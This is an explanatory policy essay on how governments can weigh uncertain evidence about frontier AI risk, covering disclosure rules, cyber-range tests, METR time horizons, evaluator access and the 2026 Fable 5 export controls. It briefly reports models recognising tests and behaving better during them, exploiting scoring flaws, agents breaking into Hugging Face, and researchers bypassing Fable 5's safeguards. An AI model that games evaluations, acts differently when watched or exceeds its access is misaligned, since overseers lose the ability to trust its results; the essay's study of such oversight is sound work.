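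Companies can also bias results without fabricating them. In one study of Facebook's benefits, Meta's researchers accepted findings that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. Researchers who worked with Meta on the 2020 election used a stricter test. People who left the platform appeared to vote for Trump 2.6% less, a difference that chance would produce only 1.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, that probability rose to 7.6%, so they did not count the effect as significant. Either standard is defensible on its own, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to using the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms.

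Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about the seventeen academics who asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024. Five of them had ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks, that they did not disclose in their text. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which.

The list gives officials good reason to distrust reassuring evidence, though some of the biases can work in the other direction. A benefit spread thinly over millions of people, such as slightly better medical advice, is as hard to measure as a subtle prejudice. A developer may also exaggerate its model's capabilities, including dangerous ones, to impress investors. Even when officials know which way the evidence is biased, they can't work out from this how large the hidden risk is.

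### Tobacco, oil and the uses of doubt

Casper and colleagues also argue from history. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies facing regulation repeatedly said the evidence was not yet good enough to act on.

Bommasani and colleagues recount the history of tobacco regulation. By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but in public they stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal rule required only a single line of warning on each packet. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on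 the packet. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Oil companies had early evidence too. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, described a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%. A Stanford engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Yet six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

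Casper and colleagues print three unsigned passages and ask readers to guess their origin, to show how little the language has changed. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote about SB 1047. The passages are hard to tell apart. But an honest sceptic would use much the same words as a dishonest one, so readers can't infer from the resemblance which kind wrote the letter.

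The histories of tobacco and climate change have different lessons. By 1964 the case against cigarettes was strong enough to meet a high standard of proof, but regulation was weak because the industry disputed and hid the evidence. Climate change is closer to frontier AI, because in 1968 the damage was still a forecast. An official who insisted on seeing the damage before acting would have waited decades, even if everyone had been honest about the evidence.

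S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while the company publicly disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because drug regulators guard against risk by demanding proof before a drug can be sold.

Some researchers suspect that the AI industry is now using the same tactic. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The researchers think this gap conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Their data can't show that delay is the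 motive. A company with first-hand knowledge of its product may have little to cite. The researchers also found little sign that businesses were using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest for the leading AI developers. Cigarette makers denied a danger they knew about, whereas several AI companies have published results suggesting that their models might soon help people make biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues expressly decline to attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies. Hiscott mentions a cynical explanation for the warnings, which is that executives who stress the danger may be presenting themselves as the only people able to manage it, hoping regulators will let them help write the rules.

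That may be true of some executives, but a critic who treats both silence and warnings as signs of bad faith leaves companies no way to show good faith. Critics would do better to look at what a company discloses about its own products, since an executive can warn about AI in general and still withhold the test result that would delay the next release. The comparison does hold here, because the companies with the best evidence would often lose money if it became public.

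### Rules that produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should start with process regulation. They compare it to requiring nutrition facts on food, and compare substantive regulation to banning an ingredient. In their view, limited understanding can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to postpone substantive regulation, and it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

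They defend crude thresholds for disclosure rules, such as one based on the amount of computation used in training, because a mistaken disclosure rule usually does less harm than a mistaken ban. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer fills in some unnecessary forms. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a ban.

They propose 15 objectives and compare how far seven jurisdictions had met them by February 2025.

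| Objective | Met in full | Met in part | Proposed, in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A government institute that studies AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | | Brazil, China |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | | US |
| 3. Documents on intended uses and basic facts | EU | China, South Korea | Brazil |
| 4. Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | China | Brazil |
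| 5. Independent risk assessments | | China, EU, South Korea | |
| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea | Brazil |
| 7. Monitoring reports after release | EU | | |
| 8. Documents on security measures | EU | China | |
| 9. Documents on computing resources | | EU | US |
| 10. Documents on shutdown procedures | | EU | Brazil |
| 11. Access to these documents for authorities and, with redactions, the public | | China, EU, South Korea | |
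| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | | | |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea | |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | | |
| 15. Incident reports | EU | | Brazil |

The EU met nine objectives in full and five in part, while Canada, the UK and the US each met only the first objective. The comparison counts laws that had passed but not yet taken effect. South Korea's act, for instance, passed in December 2024 but took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*.

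Most of the objectives require developers to document something, and the eleventh and twelfth are meant to ensure that someone reads it. Casper and colleagues expect this to change how developers behave. A careless risk assessment becomes a liability if a court can compare it with those of the company's competitors.

Since February 2025, the American position has changed the most, through state rather than federal law. After California adopted SB 53, New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, as IAPP's *The New Frontier* reports. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that makes audits compulsory, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits don't begin until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Together, the three states' laws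 now cover several objectives that Casper and colleagues marked as unmet in the US, including risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The federal government has meanwhile opposed state rules on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Elsewhere the changes are smaller. The EU now has a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with its AI Act. China has issued a second version of its AI safety governance framework. Brazil's bill was still a proposal in May 2026, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). Bengio and colleagues consider the new transparency and reporting rules too recent to judge how useful they will be.

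There is some reason to doubt that process regulation will produce evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently. One of its lawyers filed documents with invented content anyway. The policy required checking but did not specify how much that tool and task needed. An AI developer could likewise publish a long safety framework with few measurements. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that the laws in California and New York leave developers considerable discretion over what they report about the models they use internally. Process regulation produces evidence only if it requires developers to measure something and lets someone else check the result.

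### Disclosure or limits?

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly for disclosure than for limits on what companies may release, and they mostly confine their claims to disclosure. Neither their 15 objectives nor the twenty scholars' recommendations in *Science* specify when a developer must hold back a dangerous model.

Casper and colleagues' argument about bias applies to more policies than the ones they propose. If the available evidence understates harm, officials should give it less weight whether they are considering a disclosure rule or a ban. But the researchers don't say how much less.

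The two kinds of regulation can also overlap. METR (2026) explains in a comparison of these laws that a large developer in Illinois may not operate a frontier model unless it has a disclosure statement on file with the state, so a missing document could keep a model off the market.

Some critics see disclosure rules as the first step towards excessive control. Casper and colleagues answer that disclosure would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This is a good answer if policymakers read the information carefully, but less reassuring if one alarming and misleading test result reaches the newspapers in an election year.

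People who want governments to go beyond disclosure often appeal to the precautionary principle. A well-known version appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This removes an excuse for inaction but leaves open which measures to take. A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

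The usual reply is that precaution can also cause harm. If a regulator holds back a good medicine for two years, some patients die who would have lived. Similarly, a government that holds back an AI model may delay a cure or leave hospitals without a tool that finds flaws in their software. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including regulation, because each carries some risk. A restriction may also do little to improve safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that overly strict rules in the UK could deny people there the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risk, but also that doing nothing would leave them exposed to harm with few ways to defend themselves.

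The people harmed by delaying a model's release are easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. So the bias towards easily measured harms that Casper and colleagues describe can also make a restriction seem less harmful than it is.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the disagreement more precise. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p, and releasing a dangerous model causes harm costing 1,000. Holding the model back costs 40 in lost benefits, whether or not it is dangerous. A test costs 10. It catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the government holds back any model it flags.

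If the government releases the model without a test, the expected cost is 1,000p. If it holds the model back, the cost is 40.

Testing first always incurs a loss of 10. If the model is dangerous, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, with a loss of 40 from holding the model back, and a 20% chance of missing it, with a loss of 1,000. The average loss is 232. If the model is safe, there is a 10% chance of losing 40 by holding it back unnecessarily, which averages 4. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the total expected loss is 10 + 232p + 4(1 − p), or 14 + 228p.

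| Probability that the model is dangerous | Release | Test first | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16.3 | 40 |
| 5% | 50 | 25.4 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 59.6 | 40 |

Releasing the model has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that it is dangerous, is below about 1.8%. Testing has the lowest expected loss between 1.8% and 11.4%, and holding the model back does above that. So the government should sometimes hold back a model that is probably safe. An official who acts only when danger is more likely than not would release a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, for an expected loss of 300, compared with 40 for holding it back.

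The right standard depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. If the harm is 100 units, release has the lowest expected loss until the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about 27%, and the government should not hold the model back untested unless that probability exceeds 54%. If the harm is 10,000 units, release has the lowest expected loss only below about 0.18%, and holding the model back untested has the lowest above 1.3%.

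The standard also depends on how much is lost through precaution. Suppose the harm is still 1,000, but the model is so useful that holding it back means a loss of 400. Release then has the lowest expected loss if the probability of harm is at most 9.6%, and the government should hold the model back without a test only if the probability is above 73%. People who agree about this probability may still demand different amounts of evidence before a restriction because they disagree about the losses from precaution.

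They often disagree about p as well, and sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate it for an AI catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts p at 1% and would release the model, while another puts it at 20% and would hold it back. If the first is right, the expected loss is 6 higher from testing than from release, and 30 higher from holding back. If the second is right, it is 20 higher from testing than from holding back, and 160 higher from release. Testing is not the best option on either estimate, but it avoids the larger losses. This gives people who can't agree on the risk a reason to agree on gathering evidence, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

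That reason depends on a good test. Suppose some models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 40% of the dangerous ones. The expected cost of testing rises to 14 + 612p, and testing has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 3.6% and 4.2%. An official who still believed the test caught 80% could make a serious mistake. At a probability of 10%, the official would calculate an expected cost of 36.8 for testing, a little less than for holding back, but the true figure would be 75.2.

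The calculation also assumes that a society can absorb any loss. It counts a certain loss of 1,000 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, even if losing a billion would destroy the society. Many people would give up more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. It also matters whether a decision can be reversed. A government that blocks a model's release can allow it next year, but if a developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

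Finally, the example assumes that holding the model back prevents the harm. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a government that blocks this one still loses the 40 in benefits and may prevent very little of the harm.

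## How good is the technical evidence on frontier AI?

A government that tests a frontier AI model before deciding about it needs to know how often the test is wrong, but nobody has that figure. To measure it, evaluators would need a large set of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and would have to count how many the test sorted correctly. Laboratories that test athletes for drugs can check their methods this way, using samples of known content. Because AI evaluators can't do this yet, officials have to judge a finding by how the testers obtained it.

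### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences, and the testers deliberately left a route in. In April 2026, the institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Security experts reviewed its design, which has no deliberate route in.

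The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

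GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight wins on the range are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would win 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's safety framework. One criterion for that tier is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

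But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence about how often the model would succeed on others. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. It had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have stayed hidden, or kept their access after being noticed.

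A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after breaking into the network. The result is therefore better evidence of how well they can move through a company's network than of how well they can break into it. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

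The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In chemical regulation, this would be called identifying a hazard without assessing exposure. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and that it vets customers who want more help with security work. An official who wants to know what an ordinary customer could do needs a test of those measures.

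Some of these limits may make the models look less dangerous than they are. The testers had cut off internet access, which a real attacker would have. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test might also pass harder ones.

A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, worked with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and also found a sharp improvement, using different tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the harder challenges that Irregular grades "Elite", which gives some idea of the limits of its ability.

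Neither result establishes marginal risk. UK AISI has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so a government that wanted to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra because of this test would not know whether competing models were just as capable.

### From a score to a claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends starting with the claim and then asking whether the test supports it. A test can directly measure some things, such as how many of a fixed set of sums a model gets right. If the claim is about something more abstract, such as mathematical reasoning, someone also has to show that the score is a good measure of that ability. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times" is close to a direct measurement, while "GPT-6.2 Astra could break into most companies" would need evidence from many networks with people defending them.

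High benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a model does ordinary work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time. UK AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. Even a thorough test can miss an ability that appears only sometimes. A model that succeeds in one run out of five would fail 12 runs in a row about 7% of the time, and an attacker who could keep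 trying would still find the model useful.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than they would with customers. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that such recognition had become more common, and that models also find loopholes in evaluations. Recognition matters most for tests of behaviour, such as honesty, that a model can fake. A model can't fake breaking into a network, but it could still exploit a flaw in the scoring, so evaluators have to read the records of successful runs as well as count them.

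A demonstrated ability is usually stronger evidence than a failure to find one. An official who has checked the test conditions can rely on a finding that a model did something. When testers don't find an ability, it may be because they didn't look hard enough or because the model didn't show all it could do.

When a model is tested also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before selling it, and the risk then depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures.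 Apollo has an interest in concluding that meaningful external testing requires evaluators based inside the developer, because it evaluates models for a living and has been working to become such an evaluator, but the Hugging Face case does support that conclusion.

### When models outgrow the tests

UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Models solved it the first time the institute used it. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the speed of progress surprised the institute.

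METR has the same problem with its time horizons, which are probably the most widely cited measure of AI progress. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve in which the model's odds of success fall as the human time t rises:

log(odds of success) = a − b × log(t)

The time horizon is the task length t at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. On this curve, its horizon is four hours, because that is four times the shorter length and a quarter of the longer one.

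This works well when a model fails at a reasonable number of the longer tasks, but by early 2026 the best models were failing at too few. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times were also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Measuring them is slow and expensive. If two specialists each attempted 50 new 32-hour tasks, they would need 3,200 hours in total.

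METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. They also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that much valuable work has no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

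In an outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. If a law required extra safeguards once a model's horizon passed 24 hours, an error of that size could trigger the rule about four months early or late, even if everyone agreed on how fast models were improving.

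Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem with the straight-line formula by fitting a curve instead, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

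The largest doubt is whether horizons on test tasks carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lagged the tests by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

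How much this matters depends on the risk. Messy tasks that take judgment matter a great deal for forecasting job losses. But an attacker can usually tell whether an intrusion has worked, so hacking is more like the checkable tasks on which models do best. A regulator could reasonably discount METR's time horizons when planning for unemployment and take them more seriously when planning for cyberattacks.

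### What developers let others see

Better tests don't help much if the developer decides what evaluators may see and publish. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

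That reason may well be sincere, and publishing methods for faster AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions leave everyone else with an expert assessment and little of the evidence behind it. This matters more than usual because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Newsroom America reports the main result as AI possibly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. A legislator can accept or reject that figure but can't examine how METR chose between the interpretations.

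More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want developers to choose evaluators that have no other significant business with the developer and are not owned or governed by it. They also want payment never to depend on the findings, and evaluators to keep full editorial control. Companies, in their view, should bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

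On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. More access would help, but evaluators would still need good methods to turn it into findings.

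### How the International AI Safety Report weighs the evidence

Officials rarely have time to judge hundreds of studies themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing they have to a common summary. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers kept control of the content. For each risk, the report describes what researchers have observed, what they have found only in experiments, and what they still don't know. Unlike medical reviewers, the writers did not formally grade the evidence. They also ran no tests of their own and certified no models.

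Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence strongest for harms that are already happening, such as scams, blackmail and sexual imagery made without consent. Even for these harms, researchers lack systematic data on how common and severe they are. In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations, but could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

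Most of the evidence on manipulation comes from experiments, in which AI-written material can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Use of AI for manipulation outside the laboratory was documented but not widespread. Tests showed that models had knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but not that a novice could complete a weapon with their help.

The writers treat loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, as the most disputed risk. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. Early studies showed no clear effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI.

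This way of grading lets a reader separate a documented harm from a plausible one, but its terms are imprecise. Two officials may read "limited evidence" quite differently, and the phrase can describe either a small danger or one that nobody has studied well. The edition came out in February 2026, two months before any model completed The Last Ones, so its account of cyber abilities would be badly out of date for an official relying on it in December.

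### Where experts agree, and how well they forecast

Experts mostly agree that models are improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers and that AI already causes some harm. They disagree more about how soon AI will match people at everything else.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among respondents asked to assume that this happens before 2100, the median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, answered 2047. These medians are close, but they don't show how widely opinions varied within each group, and the question excluded the possibility that the milestone isn't reached this century.

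Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

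Moving every AI forecast forward by the same amount would be a mistake. Todd could score only predictions that had already come due, and people who are too cautious about next year's benchmarks can still be right, or even too bold, about 2050. The errors are also not independent. If models improve faster than expected, forecasters will underestimate progress in mathematics, software and revenue together, so ten wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake about the pace of improvement. And underestimating progress on FrontierMath doesn't imply underestimating the chance of an epidemic.

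Changes in the tests make it hard to tell whether forecasts were right. In January 2026, the median forecast of Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, was that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the two are not strictly comparable.

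The record still gives officials reason to be more suspicious than in 2024 of plans that assume a new ability is years away. UK AISI's test developers have repeatedly raised their forecasts this year.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happens after evaluators find a problem. Stephen Casper, who had earlier argued for rules that make developers produce evidence, and three colleagues reviewed 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard, using the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted.

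Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). They found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure measures visible responses. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw without saying so would count as having done nothing. It can also be hard to judge whether a finding led to a change. After the Zero Energy tests, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, but the order of events doesn't establish that the institute's findings were the reason.

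Even so, a regulator in this position can't distinguish a flaw that a company has fixed from one it has ignored. The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up. Their data don't show how often companies act privately. Requiring companies to respond would be one way to find out.

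### Which questions the evidence can answer

Some official decisions need only the kind of evidence that already exists. A government can rely on the Zero Energy result when deciding whether to warn hospitals and power companies to repair their networks quickly. The repairs are worth making whichever model an attacker uses, and it doesn't matter much whether the true success rate against real companies is 80% or 20%. A government can also use the trend in time horizons to decide how often to repeat its tests. If abilities double in under four months, about three doublings will happen between annual tests.

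Other questions can be answered with further testing. Evaluators can find out whether one model is more dangerous than its rivals by running them all on the same range with the same budget. They can find out whether safeguards reduce the danger by repeating the test with the safeguards on and paying skilled people to try to bypass them. One working bypass proves that a safeguard can fail. Whether that failure justifies withdrawing the model depends on what the bypass releases and whether people could get the same help elsewhere, which was at issue in the dispute over Fable 5.

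No current test can show that a model is safe in every use, because evaluators can't try every use and may not have found everything the model can do. Tests also can't provide a reliable probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Experts who have read the same evaluations give very different estimates, and their forecasting records cover questions about benchmarks and revenue that were resolved within months. An official who needs such a probability to justify an order will have to choose whose judgment to trust.

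## What happened when the US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that this was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Officials were acting on a report that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and some security experts replied that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't already get from other models. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them.

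### The quarrel with the Pentagon

By June, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The company let national security agencies use its Claude models, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), no American business had received this label before. The label also barred defence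 contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks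 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

The majority relied on a fear about what Anthropic might do later, which no evaluation of Claude could have confirmed or refuted. At the Pentagon, Hegseth thought Anthropic restricted its models too much, while in June the Commerce Department thought it restricted them too little. Both complaints could be sound, but the first gave Anthropic reason to be suspicious of the second.

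Relations had improved in April, when Anthropic released an early version of Mythos to 12 American technology and finance companies. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, the companies used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies. It then gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list.

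According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

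The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the bypass gave officials an opportunity to do what part of the government already wanted. The bypass was not necessarily a pretext, because the agency may have had good reasons that it could not publish.

### From release to return

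Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI and private testers worked with the company in the weeks before the release and spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards. None found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at launch that narrower bypasses were likely.

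Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody objected. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to hand over models up to 30 days before release. But the testing process was not due to start until 31 July, according to *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a critical commentary on the affair.

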